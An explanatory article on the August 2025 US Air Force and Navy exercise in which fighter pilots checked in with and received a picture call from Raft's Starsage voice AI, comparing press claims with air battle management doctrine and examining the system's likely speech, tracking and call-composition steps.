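# The August 2025 test in which US fighter pilots took directions from Raft AI's Starsage

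## What an air battle manager does

An air battle manager is an officer who watches radar and other feeds and tells pilots where aircraft are, where to go and what to engage. Starsage, a voice AI made by the company Raft, did part of this job in August 2025, when US Air Force and Navy pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took directions from it during a joint military exercise. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon's groundbreaking test* presented the event as the first of its kind.

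Air battle management is a separate career field in the Air Force. Paulson's *Air Battle Managers* quotes a captain who describes the work as making real-time decisions to achieve the mission's objective. Air University, the service's school system, calls a battle manager an "offensive coordinator", the American football coach who calls the plays. Both see the whole field and talk to the people on it, but unlike a coach's play calls, much of what a battle manager tells a pilot is not an instruction.

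An air battle manager's authority is called tactical control. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), the manual the US services share for this work, limits tactical control to directing movements and maneuvers within an area for an assigned mission. Commanding the force is a separate, broader authority. In the manual, "controller" means anyone in any service who has tactical control of an intercept or a mission, so the term covers Navy controllers aboard ships and E-2 radar aircraft as well as Air Force battle managers.

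A battle manager does not operate the flight controls and can move an aircraft only by communicating with its pilot. AI that flies an aircraft does a different task. In tests that DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July, an AI agent controlled a modified F-16 while a human pilot in the cockpit had a switch to take over.

### Where battle managers sit and what reaches them

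On the ground, air battle managers traditionally work in a Control and Reporting Center, a large mobile unit with its own radar, operations module and communications terminals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Smaller, Better Battle Management Gets a Workout* puts a full unit at roughly 350 people, 170 vehicles and 22 generators, and quotes an estimate that moving the battle management part alone takes six or more C-17 transport jets. Other managers work in the air aboard the E-3 Sentry, the jet with the large radar dome on its back. Fifth Air Force's *E-3 Sentry (AWACS)* describes the jet as combining surveillance, target detection, tracking and battle management.

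The Air Force is now buying the much smaller Tactical Operations Center-Light, or TOC-L. It packs into 35 cases on one 4,500-pound pallet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Guard Cuts Tactical Air Control Units, Adds Cyber Operators*, and combines data from 750 radar feeds on a single interface. DefenseScoop (2025) reported its use in a large Pacific exercise in July and August 2025. Brown (2025) wrote in *Next-gen TOC-L systems announced to boost agile C2 capabilities* that the Air Force also announced an upgraded version that July and expects more than 40 of them. TOC-L's built-in AI helps managers rank targets and choose actions, whereas Starsage talks to the pilot.

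These sites can manage the same battle together, whether it is real or simulated. Henley's *Forging the Fight Together* describes a ground squadron in Georgia and E-3 crews in Oklahoma managing the same simulated fight during an exercise that ran from 22 July to 8 August 2025. A center in New Mexico hosted the simulation. Battle managers are used to working from a simulated feed, in which computer-generated sensor data replaces real radar returns.

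An air battle manager receives information from several sources at once. Radar shows what is flying. Link 16, the encrypted radio data network on which US and allied aircraft share positions and tracks, adds what other sensors have found. It also carries typed messages and mission assignments back to the cockpit. The wording of these assignments varies by aircraft, so the one that the manual calls "target" appears as "Interdict" in an F-16, "COMMIT" in an F/A-18 and "Armed Recon" in an F-35. Intelligence crews report enemy radars and missile batteries, and pilots report and ask questions by voice radio.

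Air battle managers work under written orders and rules. The daily air tasking order assigns aircraft their missions, times and call signs. Special instructions and rules of engagement set out who may order an intercept, what counts as an enemy and when a pilot may shoot.

### One mission, in order

Every call in a mission gives information, offers advice or gives an order, and the format of the call partly shows which. Under ALSSA's rules, an order opens with the call sign of whoever must act. Information opens with the speaker's own call sign and needs no reply, while a question names both parties and requires one. Advice has no format of its own, but the controller signals it with the word "recommend". Commanders decide beforehand whether a controller has the authority to order something or may only recommend it.

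The controller's mission begins when the pilots check in. A pilot gives a mission number and, if nothing has changed, says "as fragged", meaning the flight matches the air tasking order. Otherwise the pilot must report what has changed, such as a missing aircraft, low fuel or a broken data link. The controller confirms that the aircraft is friendly, for instance from its coded transponder reply or its position report on Link 16. The controller also gives the aircraft's position as a bearing and distance from "bullseye", a reference point that everyone on the mission knows. If that position differs from the cockpit reading by more than three nautical miles, the pilot must resolve the difference. These steps exchange information, but the controller also gives orders, such as routing the flight to its area and moving it to another frequency.

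The controller next tallies aircraft as they arrive. Many missions have a minimum force package, the smallest set of aircraft that must be airborne and ready for the mission to go ahead. At a set time, the controller tells the mission commander who is missing and whether the rest are enough. In the manual's example, one call sign is absent but the force still meets its minimum, so the controller must know which aircraft the plan can spare to answer correctly. The mission commander, not the controller, remains responsible for making sure that the force is sufficient.

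The controller then tells pilots what they are facing in a picture call, a short standard radio report of where the enemy aircraft are and how they are grouped. Contacts within three nautical miles of each other form a group, and a group of three or more is "heavy". The controller gives the number of groups, then the location, altitude, direction and identity of each. If there are four or more groups before an intercept begins, the controller describes only the three most important. Once the intercept has begun, the controller saves words by naming the overall shape. Two groups side by side are an "azimuth", and two in line are a "range". If the groups are staggered, the controller uses an imaginary 45-degree line to decide which label applies.

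Whoever makes a picture call chooses what information to leave out. When the danger to friendly fighters matters most, the manual puts the closest threat first, then the most capable, the highest and the largest. The order can change, for example, if an enemy bomber is nearing the line at which the mission fails.

The word used for a contact in the call can also give pilots clearance to fire. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the shared dictionary of radio words, a "bogey" is a contact of unknown identity. A "bandit" is a confirmed enemy, but the word does not give permission to attack. "Hostile" means an enemy that pilots are cleared to fire at under the rules of engagement. The dictionary warns readers not to confuse this spoken "hostile" with the same word on a data link. A person or program that read a Link 16 "hostile" label aloud could therefore clear pilots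 to fire at a contact that had only been identified as hostile, unless the mission's instructions allow the label to serve as clearance.

The controller moves from describing to directing at the "commit", the decision to send fighters to intercept. Planners set the conditions for it in advance, such as a distance from a defended place or a type of enemy aircraft. The authority to commit starts with the combatant commander, the senior officer over the whole operation, and may pass down to the mission commander, a flight leader or the controller. A controller who alone holds it orders the commit, and the mission commander may only recommend one. If only the pilots' side holds it, the controller may only recommend a commit, though a recommendation and an order can differ by just one word.

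Target assignments are ambiguous in the same way. A controller may report that a dangerous group has no fighter assigned to it, which leaves the choice to the pilots, or may order a particular fighter to target a particular group. Navy controllers give the order when fighters are already within targeting range and the controller judges that their targeting is missing or unsound. Once a pilot has announced a target, the controller checks the call against the sensors and stays silent if they match. The pilot, not the controller, fires the weapon, and may do so after identifying a group as hostile when the rules of engagement allow it.

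The controller has priority on the radio until the fighters start targeting. After that, the fighters have priority, and in a close fight the controller has the lowest priority. A pilot can also say "judy" to signal that the crew has taken over the intercept and wants only essential updates.

The controller warns any pilot who is in danger. By default, the warning comes before the pilot is within 35 nautical miles of an enemy group that no fighter has taken on. It normally gives the group's bearing and range from the pilot's own aircraft, so the pilot doesn't have to work them out from bullseye. The call opens with the pilot's call sign, as an order would, but contains only information. If an aircraft strays within range of a missile battery on the ground, and attacking air defenses is not its job, the controller orders it to turn directly away and then gives the battery's location.

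Keeping friendly aircraft apart is the part of the job closest to civilian air traffic control. Under what the manual calls positive control, the controller tracks each aircraft on sensors and directs it. Under procedural control, aircraft stay apart by following agreed routes, altitudes and holding points, a method that still works when the controller cannot see an aircraft. A controller's instructions to hold at a point or change altitude are orders. In a dogfight, the pilots take over the task of staying apart, and the pilot in the supporting role is responsible for avoiding a collision.

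Fuel is a concern throughout the mission. Pilots report "yellow" when fuel or weapons are approaching the level at which they must stop, and "red" when they have reached it. The controller must arrange a replacement before the first aircraft goes red. The fuel needed to get home, "bingo", comes from the briefing, so the pilot supplies information and the controller arranges the replacement. On the way back, the controller checks that transponders show the right codes before aircraft enter a zone that friendly missile crews defend. The controller also collects a report on losses and results for the air operations center and passes on weather and runway closures. Apart from transponder corrections, nearly all of the controller's work at this last stage is exchanging information.

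### Why one manager serves several pilots

Much of what a controller transmits is useful to every pilot, so one controller with a view of the whole area can broadcast it once on a common frequency. A name like "north group" helps only if every pilot uses it for the same aircraft. Shared names keep two fighters from chasing one group while another gets through.

People on a shared voice frequency have to take turns, so the manual ranks the traffic. Emergencies come first, then confirmation of kills, then warnings and calls from aircraft under attack. Requests for help with targeting come fourth, the picture call fifth, and administration last. Controllers drop details from their reports when time is short, and the dictionary's term for a frequency that is becoming saturated or jammed is "minimize". A lost call can have grave consequences even outside combat. Fox News recalls the 2025 collision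 between an airliner and an Army Black Hawk near Washington, where investigators found that the helicopter's pilots never heard an instruction to pass behind the jet because another transmission had blocked it.

The controller's attention is limited too. Crews who want a summary of enemy air defenses should allow 30 to 60 seconds for the controller to compile it, and the manual lists a control crew's other tasks among the reasons for using procedural control. These rules show that the services expect crowded radios and busy controllers, but they do not measure how often pilots wait or what effect the delay has.

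Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, promoted the company's agent to Fox News by saying that one battle manager helps several pilots, while the agent is "one-to-one, at the beck and call of each pilot". Such an agent could save a pilot from waiting for a busy battle manager, but it would not by itself free up radio time. Several agents answering on one frequency would have to take turns, just as people do. On separate frequencies, pilots would stop hearing what the others hear, and they would have to get the common picture some other way, perhaps over Link 16.

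## What happened in the August 2025 test

Nearly everything public about the test comes from one Fox News article, published on 26 August 2025 and reprinted on Raft's website. It quotes only Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra. The article covers only a few exchanges between the pilots and Starsage, but they follow the order of an ordinary mission, so they can be compared with what a human controller would do.

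### The exchanges in order

The pilots began by checking in with Starsage. According to Fox News, they confirmed that they were on track with the mission plan, which pilots normally do by saying "as fragged". Starsage compared their reports with the day's air tasking order and a simulated sensor feed. A human controller makes much the same comparison, but ALSSA's manual also lists other check-in tasks, including a position check, airspace changes and a weather update. Fox News mentioned none of these, so it is unclear whether Starsage did them.

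Starsage then announced that the mission had its minimum force package. Controllers have a set phrase for this, "min forces met", and can establish it through their own tally or through a roll call, described by ALSSA, in which each flight answers in turn. Starsage seems to have used a tally. Fox News did not report whether any aircraft was missing, so it is hard to know how difficult the task was. If everyone was present, the software only had to match names against a list, but if a flight was absent, it would have had to work out whether the plan could do without that flight.

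Meanwhile Starsage "prepared to digitally update" the mission commander and other command agencies, according to Fox News, which did not report that a message went out. Smith, in the trade press, was less careful, writing in *Air Force, Navy Test Raft AI Air Battle Manager System During Exercise* that Starsage "helped update mission commanders".

Later in the same scenario, the pilots asked for a threat assessment. Starsage analyzed its feed and gave a picture call, reporting a single heavy group of five enemy aircraft. It found them in simulated data, and Fox News did not report whether any real jets represented them.

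Starsage seems to have both checked pilots in and directed them during the mission, two jobs that controllers often split. Under ALSSA's manual, pilots should check in on a frequency reserved for that purpose, and the controller there then passes them to another controller for the mission.

A human battle manager monitored each scenario. The only way Fox News described for a pilot to get direction from a person was to tell Starsage to call one. Fox News did not report whether any pilot did this or whether the battle manager ever stepped in, so nobody outside the test can tell how much of the result was due to Starsage.

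### The picture call, word by word

Fox News gave the content of the picture call but not its exact wording. Most of the wording can be reconstructed from the shared dictionary of radio codes, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025). Its current edition came out that April, so it applied at the time of the test. The pilots' request was probably the word "picture" itself, which the dictionary defines as a request for information pertinent to the mission.

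ALSSA allows a controller to say "single group" only when there is one known group in the whole operating area, not counting friendly and neutral aircraft. A controller who uses the label is therefore also telling pilots that the sensors have found no other unknown or enemy group there. If there is a second group, the pilots may plan their attack without allowing for it. Starsage could have made this mistake by misreading its feed, but a human controller can also make it if the radar has missed something.

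The reported call included the number five as well as "heavy". A controller gives an exact count only when the sensors allow one. If the radar shows a cluster of at least three aircraft but cannot separate them, ALSSA tells the controller to say only "heavy". A simulated feed can supply an exact count every time, but real radar often can't, so the reported call does not show how Starsage would handle a group whose aircraft the radar could not separate.

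When a controller identifies a group of aircraft, the call must include one of a short list of words, such as "bogey", "bandit" or "hostile". "Adversary", the word Fox News used for the five aircraft, is not on that list. Fox News did not report which word Starsage used, and the choice matters because only "hostile" carries clearance to fire.

A full call would also have given the group's location, altitude and direction of travel. The following call is invented, including the call sign "Granite", but it follows ALSSA's format:

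"Granite, single group bullseye two-seven-zero thirty-five, twenty-five thousand, track east, bandit, heavy, five contacts."

| Words in the invented call | Meaning | What Fox News reported |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | Call sign of the speaker, which marks the call as information | No call sign |
| single group | The only known group of unknown or enemy aircraft in the area | A single group |
| bullseye two-seven-zero thirty-five | 35 nautical miles due west of the agreed reference point | No location |
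| twenty-five thousand | Altitude in feet, to the nearest thousand | No altitude |
| track east | Flying east | No direction |
| bandit | Confirmed enemy, without permission to attack | "Adversary" |
| heavy | Three or more aircraft | Heavy |
| five contacts | Five separate sensor returns | Five aircraft |

Controllers count "contacts" and fighter pilots report "strength" so that anyone listening can tell whose sensors the number came from.

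The three-mile limit for a group applies only horizontally, so the five aircraft could have been flying at very different altitudes. When aircraft in a group are separated vertically by 10,000 feet or more, the controller reports a "stack" and gives the higher altitude first. Fox News did not report how the five aircraft were arranged.

A single group is about the easiest picture to describe. With two or more groups, a controller may have to choose a label for the formation. Three groups might be a "wall" if they are side by side, a "ladder" if they are one behind another, or a "champagne" if two are in front and one is behind. The controller must then name each group and decide which ones to locate first. If the formation changes, the controller must also decide whether new names would help the pilots or confuse them. A single group requires none of these decisions. The reported call shows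 that Starsage could turn simulated data into a short standard message. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle many groups at once.

### Whether the pilots took commands

None of the exchanges that Fox News described contains an order to a pilot. At check-in, the pilots gave Starsage information. Starsage gave them information in its announcement about the minimum force package and in the picture call. The digital updates were for the mission commander and other agencies. ALSSA's manual gives a picture call as an example of a transmission that informs and needs no reply.

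A controller with the authority to send fighters to intercept could have ended the invented call with an order, "Viper commit", which would tell the flight called Viper to go after the group. A controller could also have told a particular pilot to turn, change altitude or target the group. Fox News described no such orders and reported no simulated attack.

Fox News nevertheless wrote in its headline that the pilots "take directions from AI", and went further in a video caption, describing the jets as "tactically controlled by AI". Tactical control covers directing a jet's movements, but the article gives no example of Starsage doing this. The caption also wrongly credits the jets to the Army and Navy instead of the Air Force and Navy.

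Starsage may have given orders that the article doesn't mention, such as routing flights to their mission area after check-in, as a controller would. Information can also change what pilots do. A mission commander who hears that the minimum force is ready may start the mission, and pilots who hear about five enemy aircraft will probably change their plans. If Starsage called those aircraft "hostile", it would also have cleared pilots to fire, at least within the exercise.

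The published evidence best supports saying that pilots checked in with Starsage and received information from it. Fox News's summary says they "took directions", but none of its own examples supports that, and "took commands" is an even stronger claim. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) repeats the claim about directions in its headline, but its text says the pilots "consulted with" the system, which describes the exchanges more accurately.

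Other outlets left out more detail. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots* mentioned the sensor feed but omitted the word "simulated" and the human battle manager. AVbrief's *AI Battle Manager Tested* described Starsage as a replacement for the people who tell pilots where to fly and when to fight. Both outlets cited Fox News as their source, so they are not independent evidence that Starsage did more than Fox News described.

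### What is missing from the public record

No official account of the test from the Air Force or Navy appears to be public. Fox News named no pilot, battle manager, unit or military official, and it credited its pictures of Starsage in use to Raft. The copy of the Fox News text on the website Autonomy Global ends with an "About Raft" paragraph like those at the bottom of company press releases. The account may still be accurate, but the public has heard about the test mainly from the company that sells the system.

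The biggest gap is in the results, because neither Raft nor Fox News published response times, error rates or a comparison with human battle managers. Mishra told Fox News that Starsage improves accuracy and lets pilots make decisions in seconds that once took minutes, but it isn't clear which decisions took minutes. ALSSA allows controllers up to a minute to summarize enemy air defenses, and a picture call about one group should take less time. A pilot might still wait minutes for a busy controller or a clear frequency, but then the time saved would depend on how busy the controller was.

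Accuracy should have been easy to measure, because the organizers of a simulation can know exactly where every computer-generated aircraft is and mark each picture call right or wrong. Fox News reported that Starsage identified five aircraft. The natural reading is that five was correct, but Fox News did not say so outright.

Fox News also did not report how many scenarios, flights, pilots or radio calls there were, although its reference to "each scenario" means there was more than one scenario. It described only two announcements by Starsage, the minimum force package and the picture call. Two good examples are not enough to show that a system is reliable. Pilots should not trust a system that gets one announcement in five wrong, but if its errors were independent, it would still get two out of two right 64 percent of the time.

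It is also unclear whether the jets were in the air. Fox News wrote that the services used Starsage "on" three types of fighter, and a photo caption described a pilot in a "live combat drill". Fox News explained that the minimum force announcement meant the required aircraft were airborne and ready. These details suggest real flights, but such an announcement describes the situation inside the scenario and would sound the same if the pilots were in simulators. The simulated feed doesn't show that they were in simulators, because real jets can fly against computer-generated enemies in an exercise.

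Whether the pilots were in flight or in a simulator would change what the test shows. A pilot in flight has to deal with engine noise, heavy acceleration and an unreliable radio while talking to Starsage. A simulator can reproduce some of those conditions, but Fox News did not report which ones the pilots faced or whether they spoke over real radios.

### Which exercise it was

Fox News dated the test to August and did not name the exercise. A Fox News video caption and the Semafor article of 27 August both dated the test to "this month", which puts it between 1 and 26 August 2025, the day the story came out.

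Fox News reported that the exercise was meant to evaluate new weapons, advanced communications and battle management platforms. It cannot have been Gray Flag 2025, which ran from 5 to 19 September and began ten days after Fox News published its story. Gray Flag, an annual test event that the Navy hosts off the coast of California, does otherwise fit that description well. Brown (2025) reported in *Gray Flag 25* that the event brought together more than 2,800 people and nearly 100 aircraft from several US services and allied countries to try out new systems.

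Bamboo Eagle 25-3, the simulated fight that Henley described, matches the date better, as it ran until 8 August. Its host, the Distributed Mission Operations Center, also runs the simulation network that Starsage had used in the spring, which suggests a possible connection. However, Henley does not mention Starsage or Raft and names no fighter squadron among the participants. Henley also describes Bamboo Eagle as training for commanders and battle managers, whereas Fox News described an event for evaluating equipment. An officer at the center told Henley that the next step for this training was using AI to simulate adaptive enemies.

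The overlap in dates is weak evidence, since a large Pacific exercise also ran into August that year. The exercise where the test took place remains unidentified unless Raft or one of the services names it.

### Whether it was a first

Fox News claimed that the test was the first time US fighter pilots had taken direction from an AI air battle manager. It also claimed that, with its picture call, Starsage became the first AI system to provide real-time tactical awareness in the air battle space.

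Raft's earlier publicity makes both claims harder to accept. In a spring 2025 press release, Raft announced that Starsage had talked to "live pilots" over the center's simulation network and "provided tactical control". Raft called those achievements historic firsts too. It also said Starsage had answered a crew member's request for information in real time. If the release is accurate, pilots had worked under Starsage's control and a crew member had received battle information from it months before August.

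The two accounts could both be true. Raft did not say what the pilots in the spring normally flew, so August may have been the first time that fighter pilots took part. Alternatively, "live pilots" may only mean human pilots rather than computer-generated ones, and they could have been sitting in simulators. August might then have been the first test with jets in flight, which would be a real step forward, but Fox News did not report whether the jets in August were flying.

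Raft may also have used "tactical control" in a weaker sense than the manual's. The company gave no example of an instruction that Starsage issued in the spring, and Fox News gave none for August. Both accounts use the language of control, but neither describes a pilot moving an aircraft on Starsage's instructions.

The August event seems to be the first publicly reported test in which pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s checked in with an AI voice system and received a picture call from it. Newsmax's *AI Operations Management Tested by US Military Pilots* (2025) was more cautious than Fox News and called the event one of the earliest full-scale tests of AI in a battlefield scenario. Mishra told Fox News that "we haven't seen our enemies test any similar technology", but other countries have good reason to keep such tests secret, so Raft might not know about them.

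As of early December 2026, neither a later test of Starsage with fighter pilots nor a fuller account of the August 2025 test appeared to be public.

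## How Starsage answers a pilot's request

To handle a pilot's request for a picture call, software must turn the radio sound into text, work out who is asking for what, build one list of aircraft from several sensors, sort the aircraft into groups, phrase the call, speak it and keep a record. Raft's *Automated, Voice-Assisted Battle Management*, the product page for Starsage, lists speech recognition, the integration of sensor data and automated tactical control among its features. Neither that page nor Raft's press releases explain how the parts fit together, so much of what follows is inferred from the task and from comparable systems.

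| Stage | What Raft or Fox News has described | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | Speech recognition over live radios, with no error rate | A misheard call sign |
| Identifying the speaker and request | Replies to pilots and a crew member, but no method | An answer for the wrong aircraft, or no answer |
| Merging tracks | Radar and data link inputs, but no method | A stale or duplicated track |
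| Grouping tracks | One picture call, but no method | A wrong group count |
| Composing the call | Language models in a companion product; their use in Starsage is inferred | A fluent but false statement |
| Speaking the call | Voice replies over live radios | A late call, or one that blocks another |
| Logging | Auditable decisions in a companion product; inferred for Starsage | A record that hides the error |

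### From radio speech to a request

Suppose Starsage is using the invented call sign "Granite" and a pilot transmits "Granite, Viper One, picture". Speech recognition software first converts the sound into text. Researchers usually measure its mistakes by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct human transcript.

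Raft has not published a word error rate for Starsage, and the closest public figures come from civilian air traffic control. *ATCCaps* (2026), which introduces a collection of controller and pilot recordings, tested a version of the speech recognition model Whisper adapted to this kind of radio traffic. The word error rate was 14.85 percent on the paper's own recordings and 20.02 percent on a different collection, or roughly one word in seven and one in five. If each word in the pilot's four-word request had an independent 14.85 percent chance of error, the system would transcribe the request correctly 53 percent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in bad recordings and difficult words, so a short, clear request should be transcribed correctly more often than that.

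*ATCCaps* attributes the gap between the two collections to differences in radio channels, recording style and subject matter. Starsage could have the same trouble moving from one exercise's radios to another's. Fighter pilots' speech might be easier to recognize than airline pilots' because so much of it is fixed code words, or harder because they talk through oxygen masks and sometimes while straining against heavy acceleration.

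Call signs are a particular weakness. In the same tests, the remaining errors often involved long call signs, place names and dense phraseology. The researchers also tested whether a model could tell if a call sign matched a recording. It was right about 89 percent of the time on the paper's own recordings but only 76 to 77 percent on the other, unfamiliar collection, where it accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong call signs. The published figures imply that half the pairs were true matches, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

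The harm from a misheard call sign depends on the request. A picture call gives positions from bullseye, so it is correct for every pilot even if Starsage mistakes Viper One for Viper Two. But if a pilot asks for an enemy's bearing and range from the pilot's own aircraft, Starsage has to identify that aircraft correctly. An answer worked out for Viper Two could send Viper One looking in the wrong direction. If the reply opened with the wrong call sign, someone listening for it could catch the mistake.

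Losing a single word can also change the type of message. If static covers "Granite", the question becomes "Viper One, picture", which has the format of information and so needs no reply. Software that followed the format strictly would stay silent, and the pilot would have to ask again.

*Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) proposes a model that identifies call signs by combining the text of a controller's command with the positions of nearby aircraft. The model can sometimes recover the call sign even when the transcript is completely wrong. According to the paper, most models in this field are optimized for standard conditions, and the usual data sets often lack very noisy recordings.

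Starsage could do something similar, because it compared the pilots' check-in reports with the air tasking order and so had a list of expected flights. Raft has not said whether Starsage uses the list this way. A weakness of the method is that software that always picks the closest name on a list will misidentify a flight that joined late as one already on the list.

No software can recognize speech that never reaches the receiver, and a synthetic voice is as easy to block as a human one on the same frequency. These limits weaken Mishra's claim to Fox News that the 2025 collision near Washington, which involved a blocked transmission, "never would have happened" if the Federal Aviation Administration had had Raft's technology. Starsage might still have helped in another way, for example by detecting from position data that the helicopter was not turning and repeating the missed instruction.

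### From tracks to groups

To answer the pilot, Starsage needs a single list of the aircraft in the area. One jet can appear on radar and again in a Link 16 report, so software has to match the two tracks to the same aircraft. Such software normally uses the last known speed and heading in each report to estimate where the aircraft would be at a common time, then compares position, altitude and direction. If the reports are close enough, it merges them.

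The programmer has to choose how close two detections must be to count as the same jet. A strict limit can result in one jet being listed twice, while a loose one can result in two jets in tight formation being listed as one.

Old reports make duplicates more likely. A jet flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute. If the software doesn't adjust a 20-second-old position for the jet's movement, that position will be about 2.7 nautical miles behind the jet. This is within the three-mile limit for a group, so Starsage could count the jet twice and announce five aircraft instead of four. After 30 seconds the gap would be four nautical miles, and the same jet could appear as a second group.

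A pilot who heard only the finished call would be unlikely to catch either mistake. A battle manager watching the separate feeds might notice that the extra aircraft had the same course as a real one, or that it disappeared at the next update.

Starsage itself may not merge the data. Describing a spring 2025 demonstration, Raft called Starsage the "decision engine" and said a companion product, the AI Mission System, merged the data. In the August test, the software may have had nothing to merge, because a simulator can supply one exact position for each aircraft. A simulator can also imitate several imperfect sensors, and Fox News did not report which kind of feed Starsage received.

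The next step is to group the jets. The three-mile rule takes only a few lines of code, but it is ambiguous for some formations. If three jets fly in a line, each 2.5 nautical miles from the next, the first and last are five miles apart. A program that links neighbors will report one heavy group, while a program that requires every pair to be within three miles will report two groups.

The software could also report one group, then two, then one again if the distance between two jets drifts between 2.9 and 3.1 nautical miles. Each call would follow the rule, but pilots would hear that the enemy formation was splitting and joining when it had barely changed. A programmer can prevent this by splitting a group only when the gap is clearly over the limit. Raft has not described its grouping method, and the single group of five in August does not reveal it, because any sensible method would have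 given the same answer if those aircraft were flying close together.

### From groups to a spoken call

By now the software has a short list of facts, such as one group, five contacts, a position from bullseye, an altitude and a heading. The two main ways to turn these into a sentence are a template and a language model. A template has fixed wording with blanks for the numbers. It cannot add a group that is not in the data, but it works only for situations that its programmer foresaw. A language model writes the sentence itself from the data, so it can handle unusual requests. But it can also write "four contacts" when the data contain five, or "hostile" when they support only "bandit", and the result will be as fluent as a correct call.

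AI researchers call such false output hallucination. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *human ai mission debrief enters air force through arcade* describes the problem in ARCADE, an AI system for mission debriefs that a team there is adapting for Air Force pilots. Team member Heier said that hallucination and bias affect ARCADE as they do public language models, and that the problem is harder in ARCADE because commercial models do not use the same language as Air Force pilots. Pilots have time to question a doubtful statement in a debrief after landing, but in flight they may have to act on a false picture call within seconds.

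Raft has described checks against hallucination for the AI Mission System, but not for Starsage. In Autonomy Global's *An Exclusive Interview With Raft's AI/ML Director*, Jake Tyo discussed a set of models that check whether the output makes sense, which Raft can calibrate against human evaluators. The system also applies rules and rough tests. The article says these checks prevent hallucinations but gives no error rate with or without them.

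A picture call should be easier to check than most writing by a language model, because nearly every word in it stands for a fact on the list. A simple program could extract the group count, position and altitude from the finished sentence and block the call if any of them differed from the list. The program would catch "four contacts" in place of five, but it would miss a duplicated track, because the sentence would match the faulty list.

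The software then has to time its radio call. If it transmits as soon as the sentence is ready, it may block a pilot already talking. If it waits 15 seconds for a gap, a jet flying at 480 knots will have moved two nautical miles, so the software should check the positions again before it speaks. Raft has reported that Starsage spoke over live radios, but not how it times its transmissions or whether more urgent calls go first.

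Autonomy Global describes the AI Mission System's decisions as auditable, and Starsage presumably keeps some record too. A text-only log might not reveal a misheard call sign. If Viper One asked and Starsage heard Viper Two, the log would show a request from Viper Two and a correct answer to Viper Two. An investigator would need the original audio to find that mistake, and would also need the sensor data from when Starsage made the call to find a duplicated track.

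### Limited language models and one agent per pilot

Raft wrote in a spring 2025 press release that the AI Mission System combines "limited and large language models". The company's standard description of itself at the time also included the phrase "limited-language, voice-activated AI". Neither phrase comes with a definition, and "limited language model" is not a standard term in AI research.

The term most likely means a model restricted to the vocabulary of one job. Air battle management suits such a model because many of its radio words have fixed meanings. A model with fewer words to choose from could be small enough to run on a computer at a deployed site, without a connection to a distant data center. It would also be less likely to produce a phrase that pilots didn't recognize.

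A model with a small vocabulary can still make false statements. "Heavy, four contacts" contains only approved words but is wrong if there are five aircraft. The model might also fail to understand pilots when they use ordinary English because no code word fits. This could be why Raft pairs limited models with large ones, although the company has not explained how it divides the work between them.

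Mishra's description of the agent as "one-to-one" with each pilot could also mean more than one thing. Raft might run a separate copy of Starsage for every pilot, each with its own memory of the conversation, or one program might handle many conversations at once. Pilots would probably not notice the difference, since either design could answer without making them wait for a busy person.

If each copy of Starsage built its own picture of the airspace, one might use "north group" for aircraft that another had labeled "lead group", leaving pilots with different names for the same aircraft. Two copies might also assign the same refueling aircraft to two pilots. A single shared picture would avoid these conflicts, but an error in one aircraft's track would then reach every pilot.

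Access to data raises a similar problem. Tyo told Autonomy Global that each agent in the AI Mission System can either copy its user's access permissions or have its own. If Starsage copied its user's permissions, two pilots with different permissions could ask the same question and get different answers.

Raft's product page presents Starsage as a tool for air battle managers, not as a pilot's personal assistant. The managers are to "focus on strategy" while the software handles routine coordination. Fox News did not report how many agents ran in the August test. An announcement that the minimum force package is ready is meant for the whole force, so at least that part of the test did not need one agent per pilot.

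### The spring 2025 demonstrations

Raft's most precise performance figure for Starsage is a 99 percent success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds. The company reported this result from an event in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the Air Force's series of experiments with AI for battle management. Intelligence Community News' *Raft demos StarSage and [R] AIMS* dates the announcement to 29 April.

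The event took place at an operations center in Las Vegas. Starsage and the AI Mission System worked with simulated radar, data link, chat and voice feeds, and people oversaw everything they did. Raft did not mention live aircraft. The software's tasks included identifying threats and assigning friendly aircraft, more than the picture call Fox News described in August.

Raft did not say how many formations Starsage faced or what counted as a success. "Responding" could mean anything from displaying an alert to proposing a complete plan of attack. The figure also covers only hostile formations, so it doesn't measure how often Starsage mistook friendly or neutral aircraft for enemies. A program that labeled every formation hostile would score 100 percent on identification by this measure, while putting friendly and neutral aircraft in extreme danger.

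It is also unclear when the timing for the two-second limit started and stopped. The invented picture call in the previous section has 18 words and would take about six seconds to say at three words a second, so Starsage cannot have finished a spoken call of that length within the limit. The timing may have stopped when Starsage began to speak or when a result appeared on a screen. It may have started when a formation appeared in the feed or only after the software had merged the tracks.

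Raft added that Starsage adapted its algorithms in real time in response to operator feedback. That could be useful, but it makes the 99 percent harder to interpret because the software may have changed during the event. According to Raft, the Air Force also assessed completeness and operator confidence, but Raft published no results for either and no score for human battle managers on the same task.

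Raft's other demonstration that spring used more real equipment. At Project Convergence Capstone 5, a large military exercise, Raft ran Starsage from an operations center at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and connected it to two TOC-L units, one at Nellis and one in Guam. Starsage used live radios through the TOC-L communications server. The connection worked only after Raft's engineers found and fixed a fault in one of the server's filters. The Air Force had not known about the fault, which apparently kept audio from reaching the speech recognition software.

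The audio was poor, with static and feedback. According to Raft, operators judged Starsage's communication to be "nearly flawless", and the system's understanding of incoming speech "stunned engineers". An operator can judge whether a synthetic voice is clear, but measuring how well Starsage understood people would require comparing its transcripts with what they had said, and Raft published no such comparison.

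Raft described live radios in connection with the TOC-L units, but it said Starsage reached the pilots through the Air Force's simulation network. The company did not report that Starsage had spoken by radio to a pilot in flight.

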